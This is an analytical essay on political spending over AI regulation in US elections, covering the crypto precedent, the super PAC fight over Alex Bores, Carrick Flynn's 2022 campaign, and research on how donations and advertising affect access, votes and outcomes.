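Congress became friendlier to the crypto industry. The House passed a pro-crypto bill with support from both parties in May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat. Both chambers also passed a bill on the custody of crypto assets, which President Biden vetoed at around the same time. Neyman credits Fairshake with "scaring Congress into opposing crypto regulation", and Smith calls the current Congress "cartoonishly pro-crypto". Molly White, a critic of the industry, writes that politicians have since proposed or passed legislation that the industry drafted.

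The timing is consistent with deterrence, but also with other explanations. One is that Fairshake helped to remove critics of crypto from Congress, which would change how Congress voted even if no member feared the group's spending. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into the 2024 elections, according to the Los Angeles Times, including $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, the crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee. They also backed successful primary challengers to two House Democrats whom an industry group had rated among crypto's harshest critics.

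Fairshake's preferred candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. That record exaggerates Fairshake's power to decide elections, because it backed many safe incumbents. Those winners might still have voted with the industry out of gratitude. Crypto's position had also improved before Porter's defeat. In January 2024, regulators approved funds that hold bitcoin, which helped the market recover and made crypto more respectable. Later that year, both presidential candidates courted the industry.

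Vote totals can't separate these causes. A better test would be to track critics of crypto who stayed in office and received nothing from Fairshake. If fear changed their behaviour, those facing difficult elections should have softened their positions more after March 2024 than those in safe seats.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future gives policy reasons for opposing Bores. An early ad from the group warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Bloomberg in February 2026 that consumers could have protection "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". Someone who believes that state laws would slow a vital industry has reason to oppose their best-known sponsor,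 regardless of what lesson other politicians draw from the campaign against him.

Observers outside Leading the Future think it also aims to deter other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the super PACs on both sides were partly signalling to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future's message was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. In his *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman said he thought the group aimed to take credit for a loss that Bores, an underdog, was likely to suffer anyway. The attacks could therefore deter other politicians even if they slightly raised Bores's chances, which Neyman believed they had done by winning him favourable coverage.

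The ads followed the Porter model. Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores over his past work at Palantir, a data company that contracts with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work with ICE. He also pointed out that a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future.

A group that attacks one candidate to influence other politicians needs them to know why, but the attack works better on voters who don't know. Bores benefited from this by telling voters the reason himself, and in February he said the group's openness about its motives had been "nothing but a benefit so far". Crypto critics had less to gain from doing the same, because few voters cared about crypto either way.

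Neyman expected legislators to draw very different lessons from a one-point win for Bores and a one-point loss, though he thought they would be wrong to do so. With 90,000 people voting, about 900 of them switching between the two leading candidates would turn one result into the other, so both would be almost the same evidence about the power of Leading the Future's money. The legislators' reaction would make a narrow win worth more to a donor than the seat alone, and a narrow loss more damaging.

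### Whether legislators have changed their behaviour

Neyman makes the most direct claim that the threat is working. In his April update, he reports hearing from friends in Washington that people were advising members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions. He doesn't identify the members or the people advising them, and the members may not have followed the advice.

Doug Calidas, head of government affairs at the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gave Bloomberg a similar account two months earlier. Speaking of Fairshake, he said, "Democrats and Republicans are scared they're going to replicate that model." Calidas's job involves talking to legislators, so he may well know what they fear. But he and Neyman both want donors and politicians to take the threat seriously, and neither names a legislator who dropped a bill or changed a vote.

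Members of Congress are still talking about AI. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in both chambers by mid-September, though some of them would help the industry grow. The following day, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, criticised Democrats for panicking about the technology when they could use existing laws. Micah Lasher, who defeated Bores, promised on election night that he would not take his cues from either AI company on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Rogelberg describes Lasher's AI regulation agenda as the same as Bores's.

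These examples suggest that the super PAC has not silenced legislators in general, but it could still deter them later in the process, when a sponsor has to call in favours to get a vote or refuse amendments that weaken the bill. Introducing a bill requires little of a member, and the industry has no reason to attack a bill that isn't advancing. Federal AI legislation had stalled by June, according to WUWM, even though both parties agreed that Congress should act. Fear of the super PAC could be one reason, but Congress had also struggled to pass technology laws before the group existed.

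A reader of Neyman's update suggested that being the subject of attack ads is unpleasant, whatever their effect on a politician's chances. Members may therefore want to avoid a fight even if they overestimate what the ads can do.

### The case for a counterweight

Supporters of AI safety spending argue that legislators will more readily risk leading on AI regulation if they can expect campaign support. Brad Carson of Public First Action told Bloomberg that the industry's attempt to "replay the crypto battle means that we have to engage". He thinks his side has an advantage that crypto's critics lacked, citing polls in which more than 80% of adults want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. Kovacevich describes the group's message, that politicians who lead on regulation can count on its support, as the reverse of Leading the Future's.

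Direct contributions could send the same message. *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* calculates that a thousand people giving the $7,000 maximum would provide $7 million that campaigns could spend as they liked, about as much as any cause can raise this way. It also recommended giving to Bores on his first day, partly because a visible stream of money for safety might ease other politicians' fears. It attributes AIPAC's strength to its many committed donors who can afford to give the maximum. People who work in AI or are effective altruists could form a similar donor base.

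A counterweight has one practical advantage over a deterrent, which is that its donors can wait to see whom the industry attacks and concentrate their money there. In the Bores race, super PACs on the safety side spent $19 million against Leading the Future's $8 million, by Rogelberg's figures. Given that spending, the sponsor of a future safety bill can reasonably expect help but can't count on it being enough, since Bores lost. Some critics also think such spending provokes the industry to spend more.

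Money is only one way to weaken the threat. If Leading the Future's attacks improved Bores's chances, such attacks work less well than legislators fear. A reader of Neyman's update proposed persuading prominent political commentators to say so, which would cost far less than another super PAC. Bores's loss makes that argument harder to make.

Another campaign tries to make the industry's support a liability for candidates. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* asks politicians to pledge to reject the super PAC Leading the Future, and its organisers claim a coalition of more than 50 groups. The pledge could discourage candidates from welcoming the super PAC's help, but it can't prevent attack ads, which a super PAC can run without anyone's permission.

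### Money and access

Donors also give to build relationships with sitting members. Legislators in safe seats may not need the money to be reelected, but they can pass it to colleagues or the party and earn goodwill that helps them win a leadership post. In return, donors hope the legislators will listen to their views. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that seeks to reduce the influence of money in politics, told WUWM that AI spending "helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes legislation.

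It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether donations cause this kind of access, because interest groups tend to give to legislators who already agree with them and might have met with them anyway. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) used a randomised experiment to avoid this problem.

The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked for meetings with 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. In each district, it had recruited about a dozen of its members who had given to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar legislators and picked one office from each set at random. The group told that office that the people asking for the meeting were donors,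 and told the other two only that they were constituents. The emails were otherwise the same.

The table shows how often each group of offices provided a meeting at each level.

| Most senior person at the meeting | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
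| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Being known as donors made little difference to whether people got a meeting, but a large difference to whom they met. Eight of the 64 offices told that the people were donors offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. These counts are small, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for meetings with members themselves, where a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

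The emails described the attendees as active donors but did not say that any of them had given to the member in question. For AI safety donors, this suggests that a record of giving to candidates like Bores might help them get meetings in other offices. However, Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that staff may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The experiment also provides little evidence about what the meetings achieved. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two experimental groups, and Congress never voted on it.

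### Contributions, votes and company value

Researchers have had more trouble showing that contributions change votes. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 survey by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, who reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. The three also tested House votes between 1978 and 1994, using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of how often each member voted its way. When they compared legislators with their own earlier records, changes in contributions had no detectable effect on the ratings, while a change in the party holding the seat moved them by more than 30 points out of 100.

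They did acknowledge that money might matter in narrow areas of policy. One study they cite estimated that sugar producers' contributions saved the industry's subsidy in a 1985 House vote. AI law may be more like sugar policy than taxation in that few voters choose a candidate because of it. Rogelberg reports a poll of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

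Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether campaign contributions affect companies' share prices. If politicians reward the companies that fund them, a company should gain value when its candidate wins. They examined nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies, and compared companies whose candidates had barely won with companies whose candidates had barely lost. *Quid Pro Quo*, their summary for the Cato Institute, reports almost identical returns for the two groups. A second test, based on betting odds during Senate campaigns, had the same result. They could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value. Favours could still be worthwhile within that limit, since 0.3% of a $100 billion company is $300 million. Another study, *Campaign Finance Regulations*, found that major decisions on campaign finance rules had no apparent effect on the share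 prices of the companies involved.

However, a newer paper, *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting* (Lalisse, 2022), found that knowing who funded a legislator helped predict the legislator's votes, even after accounting for party. This could still be because donors choose legislators who already agree with them.

Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025), in *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, come closer to showing causation. They matched legislators' votes on particular bills to survey answers from constituents with different incomes. After the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision in 2010, legislators' agreement with the three highest income groups rose by 2.1 percentage points, and their agreement with the three lowest fell by 4.2. The shift was larger among legislators who depended more on the top 1% of donors. To check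 that the money was responsible, they used the deaths of large donors, which cut a politician's funding for reasons unrelated to how the politician votes, and found that the effect remained.

This working paper is more relevant to the AI networks than the older studies, because it includes super PACs and money from a few very rich people. But its results were strongest on fiscal bills, where the wealthy tend to agree. Wealthy donors disagree about AI regulation, so their influence may partly cancel out.

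None of the studies that found little effect tested deterrent spending. They mostly compared legislators or companies by who gave money to whom, but a threat can influence legislators who never receive a dollar or face an attack ad. Kalla and Broockman liken the mistake to police deciding that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. A study comparing the politicians Leading the Future attacked with those it left alone would have the same problem. If the attack on Bores frightened everyone equally, the comparison would show no effect.

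## The case against electoral politics for AI safety groups

Some people who want AI safety laws think AI safety groups should stay out of elections. Much of their case draws on a 2022 race in which effective altruists and a cryptocurrency billionaire backed Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate, for a new House seat in Oregon. He lost badly, and his supporters disagreed about what to learn from it.

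### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Flynn grew up poor in Oregon, studied law at Yale and co-founded a centre for AI governance at Oxford University, according to the biography he supplied for Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. He had also worked on pandemic preparedness, which attracted many of his donors. The Biden administration had published a $65 billion plan to prevent future pandemics, and Congress had funded almost none of it. Flynn's supporters hoped that a member of Congress who made the plan a top priority could get it passed.

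Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, estimated that individual effective altruists gave Flynn's campaign about $900,000. *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (Willamette Week, 2022) counted $14 million spent on Flynn's behalf. More than $11 million of that came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. House Majority PAC, the campaign arm of the Democratic leadership in the House, added $1 million.

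Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the Democratic primary with twice as many votes as Flynn. The table combines Ballotpedia's final results with the newspaper's figures for spending by each campaign and its allied super PACs. It leaves out two candidates who each won less than half a percent of the vote.

| Candidate | Votes | Share | Spending per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% | $101 |
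| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% | $1,217 |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% | $367 |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% | $41 |
| Matt West | 5,658 | 8.0% | $198 |
| Kathleen Harder | 5,510 | 7.8% | $80 |
| Teresa Alonso Leon | 4,626 | 6.5% | None reported |

The newspaper published its figures eight days after the election, apparently before the count was complete. Dividing $14 million by Flynn's final vote count gives about $1,070 per vote, still more than ten times Salinas's figure. These are averages, though, and Stein-Perlman warned against treating them as prices. Salinas's cost per vote could be low because people already wanted to vote for her, not because her advertising worked better.

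Local reporters concentrated on the money, and Bankman-Fried's role "dominated headlines throughout the race", according to *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (Stites and Brynelson, 2022). Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District* (2022) revealed that Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, although he had lived abroad for much of that time. He also angered environmentalists by criticising efforts to protect the spotted owl. Six of the nine Democratic candidates issued a joint statement condemning House Majority PAC's intervention, as Oregon Catalyst's *Will candidate Carrick Flynn’s $8M do the trick?* reported. Protect Our Future finished with a burst of attack ads against Salinas, which Willamette Week thought made no difference.

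### What supporters and critics learned

Flynn's supporters pointed out that he had come second of nine candidates despite having no political experience and few local allies. They concluded that the next candidate should have a local record. Bankman-Fried had also spent between $1 million and $2 million supporting each of several more experienced candidates that year. Their opponents called them tools of the crypto industry too, but the attack mostly failed, and several won or were on course to win. One supporter guessed that over 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they did the local work first, but nothing in the Oregon result supports that estimate.

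The milder lesson did last, and it shaped Jeff Kaufman's later decision to support Alex Bores.

Klee, who sympathises with effective altruism, wrote in *How to win an election* that the movement had "spectacularly fumbled its first foray into electoral politics". A Democratic organiser from the district said she saw three Flynn ads in one hour of television, but voters still asked her what he had done. By her count of federal records, fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family had given to him, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from Oregonians. She thought Flynn's donors would have done more for pandemic preparedness by approaching Salinas.

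They had instead helped make Salinas's campaign harder. *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6*, an appeal to effective altruists that autumn, complained that her supporters had needed to "dig deeply in their pockets" to answer the ads. She won the general election by only 2.4 percentage points. If she had lost, donors who mostly favoured Democrats would have helped elect a Republican.

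### Influencing officials instead of electing them

A few months after the primary, one effective altruist argued that the movement should not try again, even with better candidates, because Congress already had members who supported the pandemic plan. The most likely obstacle was the Senate, where a minority can block most bills, and a new House member could do nothing about that. Of the 101 representatives who entered the most recently completed Congress, only 14 had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed.

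According to this argument, electoral politics would also harm the movement itself. Candidates must take positions on issues such as abortion and taxes, so they gain opponents who don't object to their views on pandemics or AI. Those opponents then have a reason to attack the movement behind the candidate. Nearly all effective altruists live where only a Democrat can win, so the movement would in practice become a faction of the Democratic Party.

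The economist Robin Hanson suggests an alternative. He compares politics to a tug of war and advises people to pull the rope sideways. Political scientists have found that a single left–right dimension accounts for about 85% of the variation in congressional votes. Both parties pull hard along that line, but few people resist a pull in another direction. A small movement with money, expertise and no organised enemies can therefore achieve more by persuading officials already in office, or by joining their staff, than by competing for seats. The organiser from Flynn's district, who had also worked as a lobbyist, agreed that committee chairs were better targets than newcomers because chairs control the agenda.

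The New York primary is a newer example for this side. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to a report republished by Encode. Safety-minded super PACs therefore spent heavily to elect one supporter of the law instead of another, and the winner has no obligation to them. Neyman would answer that co-sponsoring a law is not the same as championing it, and that Leading the Future had turned the race into a test of whether politicians could safely lead on the issue.

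AI regulation also fits the rope metaphor less well than pandemic preparedness did. The 2022 argument was conditional on politicians and the public caring little about existential risk, and on neither party having claimed the issue. An industry-funded network now fights hard against stronger state laws. Voters still rank AI low, but Rogelberg reports that it rose more in importance than any other issue in the same survey. Staying out of elections no longer guarantees that AI safety groups will have no opponents, and it may leave sympathetic officials to face those opponents alone.

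The two approaches also overlap. Incumbents run for re-election, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donations can help advocates get meetings with them. Even the 2022 argument had exceptions for working on campaigns and for individuals who decided to run. It was about a movement recruiting and funding many candidates of its own, so it applies better to Flynn's campaign than to a donation to Bores, who was already in office when he took up AI safety.

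### Resentment of outside money

Outside money gives rival candidates something to campaign against. The manager of a rival Oregon campaign told Willamette Week that spending on that scale could only make the race "a referendum on Carrick". One late poll found that 26% of voters viewed Carrick Flynn unfavourably, compared with 7% for Salinas.

The AI industry's political spending also drew a backlash in 2026. Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican, attacked super PAC and "tech oligarch" money while winning a seat in Utah's state Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. In New York, Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future targeted him, according to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin credits the backlash with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes" of winning, but Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, so he has a reason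 to call the attacks a mistake.

If voters resent money this strongly, safety donors should expect it to hurt them too, and Lasher's victory speech rebuked both sides. The donors' best reply is that voters resent money most when they know little else about the candidate. Flynn's ads reached people who had never heard of him, while the experienced candidates Bankman-Fried supported could point to a record. But those candidates received much less of his money, so their success doesn't show that a good record would protect someone who receives $14 million.

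### Losing a reputation for neutral expertise

Legislators consult AI safety researchers partly because the researchers seem to have no stake in who wins elections. That may be harder for researchers to claim if their colleagues are paying for attack ads. According to a reader of *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, who admitted this might be wrong, Coefficient Giving usually avoids funding candidates through its political arm because the damage to its reputation could spread to the causes it supports.

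Campaigning can also discourage conversations that advocates want. In *The Flood*, an essay on AI politics, Leicht imagines a politician who cares deeply about frontier safety but disagrees with most advocates about privacy, copyright or the economy. Leicht would like to hear such a politician's ideas, but worries that anyone who tries something new now expects "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it." He doesn't blame the groups that chose this strategy, since no single super PAC can support every approach.

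The safety groups have also drawn criticism from people who want stricter rules than they do. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, described the institutional AI safety coalition as comfortable with the industry and said it was "spending a lot of dollars to go after us", meaning people who want to pause AI development.

Flynn's campaign damaged effective altruism less than some had feared. His rivals attacked his crypto funding and his inexperience but mostly ignored effective altruism, and national newspapers covered the movement fairly kindly. Sceptics reply that crypto was an easier target. AI safety campaigns offer no such distraction, because the donors' cause is itself the issue in dispute.

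Defenders of political work say neutrality does harm that people overlook. When prominent figures never discuss politics in public, newcomers conclude that it doesn't matter, and researchers don't study how particular politicians are likely to affect AI policy. The movement then plans with a poor understanding of the US government, which may influence AI more than any other institution. Some of these defenders still want most organisations to stay neutral, but would like openly partisan Republicans and Democrats who care about existential risk to work within their own parties, speaking for themselves and not for the cause.

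The law already requires some of this separation by barring research charities from supporting candidates. The separation works only if legislators treat the charity and the super PAC as different organisations, which is hard when donors and staff move between them. A later section discusses how far the cause then becomes identified with one party.

### Group enthusiasm and rushed appeals

Stein-Perlman criticized how effective altruists decided to support Flynn. Well-known members announced that they had donated the maximum, others followed within about a day, and hardly anyone discussed how much each extra dollar improved his chances. Readers upvoted weak arguments for Flynn and downvoted some reasonable doubts. One commenter thought it obvious that community leaders would punish criticism.

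At least one supporter, who had given the maximum to the primary campaign and telephoned voters, kept several worries to himself until after the vote, including Flynn's poor ratings and lack of local donors. He feared that journalists would pick up any criticism, and he saw nobody else raising the same points. Supporters of a campaign are under pressure to withhold criticism until the election is over, when it is too late to inform donations to that campaign, whereas criticism of a charity can still be useful the following year.

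Several people thought Stein-Perlman was reading too much into one loss. A back-of-the-envelope estimate had circulated, though he considered it far too optimistic. Political data specialists had judged early donations worthwhile but not later ones. One donor, whose public endorsement Stein-Perlman had quoted, said he had talked to the campaign staff and read about the district before giving. He might have kept his money had he known a super PAC would spend millions, and he regretted recommending the gift so strongly. The donor also doubted that critics faced real punishment, though he agreed that poor arguments in favour met less resistance than poor arguments against. Stein-Perlman thought the donations were reasonable, but argued that a community giving $900,000 has reason to take more care than would be worthwhile for a single $3,000 gift.

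By that standard, the appeal for Bores was a clear improvement. Neyman published his assumptions, and Dickens independently rebuilt part of the model. But Neyman's appeal came out on the day Bores announced and urged people to give that same day. Neyman valued a launch-day dollar at 2.5 later ones and a dollar given some weeks afterwards at 2, so a donor who waited for someone to check the numbers would have lost about a fifth of the gift's value. For a donor unsure whether the estimate was right to within a factor of ten, a second opinion would have been worth that loss.

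### Spending that provokes more spending

Spending in the Oregon primary escalated within a few weeks, and each group could say it was only responding to another. About ten days after the rival candidates protested against House Majority PAC's support for Flynn, BOLD PAC, a Hispanic Democratic group, began spending on Salinas, and it eventually spent about $1 million. Protect Our Future turned to attack ads in May.

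Adam Kovacevich thinks AI safety advocates started the larger contest. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in legislation. "Absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily."

His claim, though, is about lobbying for laws, not campaign donations. If he is right, the safety side could have avoided the fight only by not pursuing the laws. The sequence of events also makes it unlikely that Anthropic was the sole cause. Legislators wrote SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and Anthropic gave SB 1047 only tentative support after amendments. Amodei later said in an interview that the company had "mixed feelings" about that bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Investors had meanwhile seen Fairshake succeed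 in 2024 with a method they could copy.

The AI industry moved first on campaign money. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. Public First followed that November with plans to spend $50 million to $100 million to counter it, according to Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Eth had earlier predicted that, unless something changed, the AI industry would dominate politics much as crypto had. For people who share that forecast, refusing to respond would have let the industry dominate.

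Responding to the industry's spending can still make things worse. By late June 2026, safety-minded PACs, which entered second, had spent nearly $28 million on elections, against $22 million from their opponents. Attacks also help their targets raise money. Public First Action reported raising $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of Bores's defeat, and its organisers credited anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios. Leading the Future can presumably use the safety side's spending to raise money from its own donors.

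In an article on Encode's website, Brad Carson called the New York loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", claiming that pressure from his super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson runs one side of the contest and has donors to reassure, so he has reason to describe the loss favorably. A better sign that the escalation had worked would be the industry spending less against the next sponsor of a safety bill.

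### Money from an AI company

Much of the safety side's money comes from Anthropic or its employees, and critics say this spending serves the company. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulator. Sacks uses the term to mean that a leading company frightens the government into adopting rules that the company can afford to follow but its competitors can't.

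The mechanism is plausible, because testing, audits and paperwork cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than a big one. Sacks renewed his criticism in August 2026, arguing that a regulatory agency would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). A July opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), claimed in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

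Anthropic answers that the rules it asks for would apply to Anthropic itself. In its February announcement of the gift to Public First Action, the company says that good policy means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. Amodei (2025) points out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, an exemption that Anthropic supported and had proposed in an early form. He says harming start-ups "makes no sense for us", since they are among Anthropic's most important customers. In his 2026 reply to critics, he says the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier developers while giving smaller competitors an advantage.

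The revenue threshold is good evidence that SB 53 wasn't meant to crush start-ups, but it doesn't settle whether regulation would help Anthropic against companies its own size. A developer that already tests its models and publishes its safety plans would pay less to comply than a rival starting from nothing. By July 2026, Anthropic was also asking for measures beyond transparency, including independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block dangerous models. These stronger rules would raise costs for every frontier company, though not necessarily equally.

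Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. A government can stop a company from offering a model on its own servers, but it can't easily recall downloaded copies. Strict deployment rules could therefore burden companies that release their models openly more than Anthropic, which sells access to closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, and told critics in August that he wanted rules that allow such models while addressing their particular risks.

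A law also isn't bad just because a company benefits from it. Kahn compares AI rules to food safety rules. Restaurant chains probably find those easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are safer. Likewise, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president have money at stake in lighter rules, but that alone doesn't make those rules wrong. A voter or legislator who can't judge the policy directly still has reason to discount both networks' claims.

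For safety advocates who don't work at Anthropic, the main danger may be that nobody believes they are independent of it. Rogelberg's article described the New York race as a contest between two AI companies, although Anthropic's gift to Public First Action could not legally pay for election work. Personal gifts also get linked to the company. When Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, the Washington Examiner's headline was *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. But Sacks made his accusation four months before Anthropic first gave to Public First Action, so turning down the company's money would not have fully protected the movement from such claims.

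### Objections to particular kinds of spending

Some critics accept campaign work but object to how safety groups do it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated from early filings that unnamed donors other than Anthropic had given at least $5.5 million to Public First Action's super PACs through Public First Action itself. Secrecy is especially awkward for a group whose first policy demand is transparency from AI companies. Some donors may have good reason to stay private, since a public record of giving can harm a career, but voters still can't tell whose interests an ad serves. Public First Action could fix this by funding election work only from donors who agree to be named, but it would lose whatever the others give.

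Another complaint is about the scale of spending. A super PAC can flood a district with ads whether or not anyone there supports the candidate, as Protect Our Future did. Capped contributions are less likely to overwhelm a race, but they can come from outside the district just as easily. One Flynn supporter noted that only 2.5% of the donations to Flynn came from Oregon. A donor worried about resentment could check how many local people have given before contributing. Other critics objected more to the late attack ads on Salinas than to the amount spent, and some effective altruists found the ads both dishonest and ineffective. A super PAC could rule out such ads in advance.

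Someone who gives $7,000 openly to an experienced legislator with local support avoids most of these problems. The gift is too small to set off much counter-spending by itself, and it doesn't require a movement to run candidates. But donors who follow the same recommendation can all make the same mistake, and a campaign's rivals can add up their gifts and describe the donors as one bloc.

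## How much campaign spending changes who wins

Eric Neyman's case for donating to Alex Bores rested on an informed guess that every $300 of advertising would bring one more vote. Political scientists have studied campaign spending for decades, and most find that the money itself wins fairly few votes, enough to decide a close race but seldom any other. The effect is probably larger in primaries than in general elections, but researchers have run very few experiments in primaries.

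### Why the candidate with more money usually wins

According to a popular statistic, the highest spender wins 90% of the time. Incumbents account for much of that. In 2020 the average House incumbent raised over $2.7 million, the average challenger raised a little over $400,000, and 96% of incumbents won, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Money's Not Enough* (2022). The institute opposes limits on political spending, so it has a reason to play down the effect of money. But its explanation is sensible: incumbents attract both money and votes because they are well known and already have a network of supporters.

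Donors and parties also favor the most promising challengers and the most endangered incumbents, as LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* explains. A simple comparison of challengers who spent a lot with those who spent little therefore overstates the effect of money, because some of the big spenders' extra votes came from being good candidates. The same comparison understates the effect for incumbents. They raise the most when they are in trouble, so their spending can look useless or even harmful.

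The 2026 Senate primaries illustrate how hard it is to isolate the effect of spending from raw totals. Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026) reports that Haley Stevens and her allies in Michigan spent $52 million on television and radio, ten times as much as Abdul El-Sayed's side, and lost by one point. In Minnesota, Peggy Flanagan's side spent $3.3 million to Angie Craig's $13.8 million, and Flanagan won by 20 points. Senator John Cornyn of Texas had seven times his opponent's advertising budget and lost the Republican runoff 64% to 36%. But in the Democratic primaries in Texas, Maine and Iowa, the side that advertised more won. Stevens might have lost by far more without the money, and Cornyn's loss may partly reflect President Trump's endorsement of his opponent.

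### Separating the money from the candidate

In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, Levitt (1994) addressed this problem by comparing House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. A candidate's appeal and a district's party leanings change little between such elections, so comparing the change in votes with the change in spending mostly removes their influence. Levitt's estimates of the effect of challengers' spending were about a tenth of those in previous studies, and he concluded that spending has an "extremely small impact", whoever does the spending.

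Rematches are unusual, however, and they don't remove every difference. If a challenger's prospects improve before the second race, both candidates may raise more as a result. Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, instead used instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on differences in spending caused by circumstances unrelated to how well a candidate was going to do. He estimated that the incumbent's spending advantage adds about 6% to the incumbent's vote in an average Senate race. An effect of that size would decide many elections, so the early research did not settle the question.

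Television advertising has since provided a much larger test. Three political scientists collected county results from more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018, from president down to state treasurer. They used the fact that American broadcasters sell airtime by media market, a group of counties that receive the same stations. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a market's border can be very alike and still see different numbers of political ads. Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania, for example, each gave Mitt Romney about 58% of the vote in 2012, but they belong to different markets. Campaigns rarely choose a market for the sake of its border counties, so the difference in ads there is close to accidental. As a check, the researchers tested whether ads from future elections appeared to affect current results, and found that they did not.

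The border comparison produced much smaller estimates. In presidential races, the estimated effect of a 100-ad advantage fell from 0.158 percentage points of the vote in the simplest analysis to 0.018 points in the strictest, about a ninth of the size. The effects were larger for offices lower on the ballot, as the table shows.

| Office | Vote share gained from a 100-ad advantage | Estimated cost per vote |
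|---|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 points | $365 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 points | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points | $125 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 points | – |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points | – |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points | – |

Ads probably have more effect in races for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In one series of surveys, nearly half of respondents could not place House candidates on a left–right scale, and ads reduced that ignorance much more for House candidates than for presidential ones. The ads had no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out, so they seem to work by persuading people who would vote anyway. Moving from one extreme of advertising balance to the other changed the House vote by only about 0.9 points, enough to decide a race within a point.

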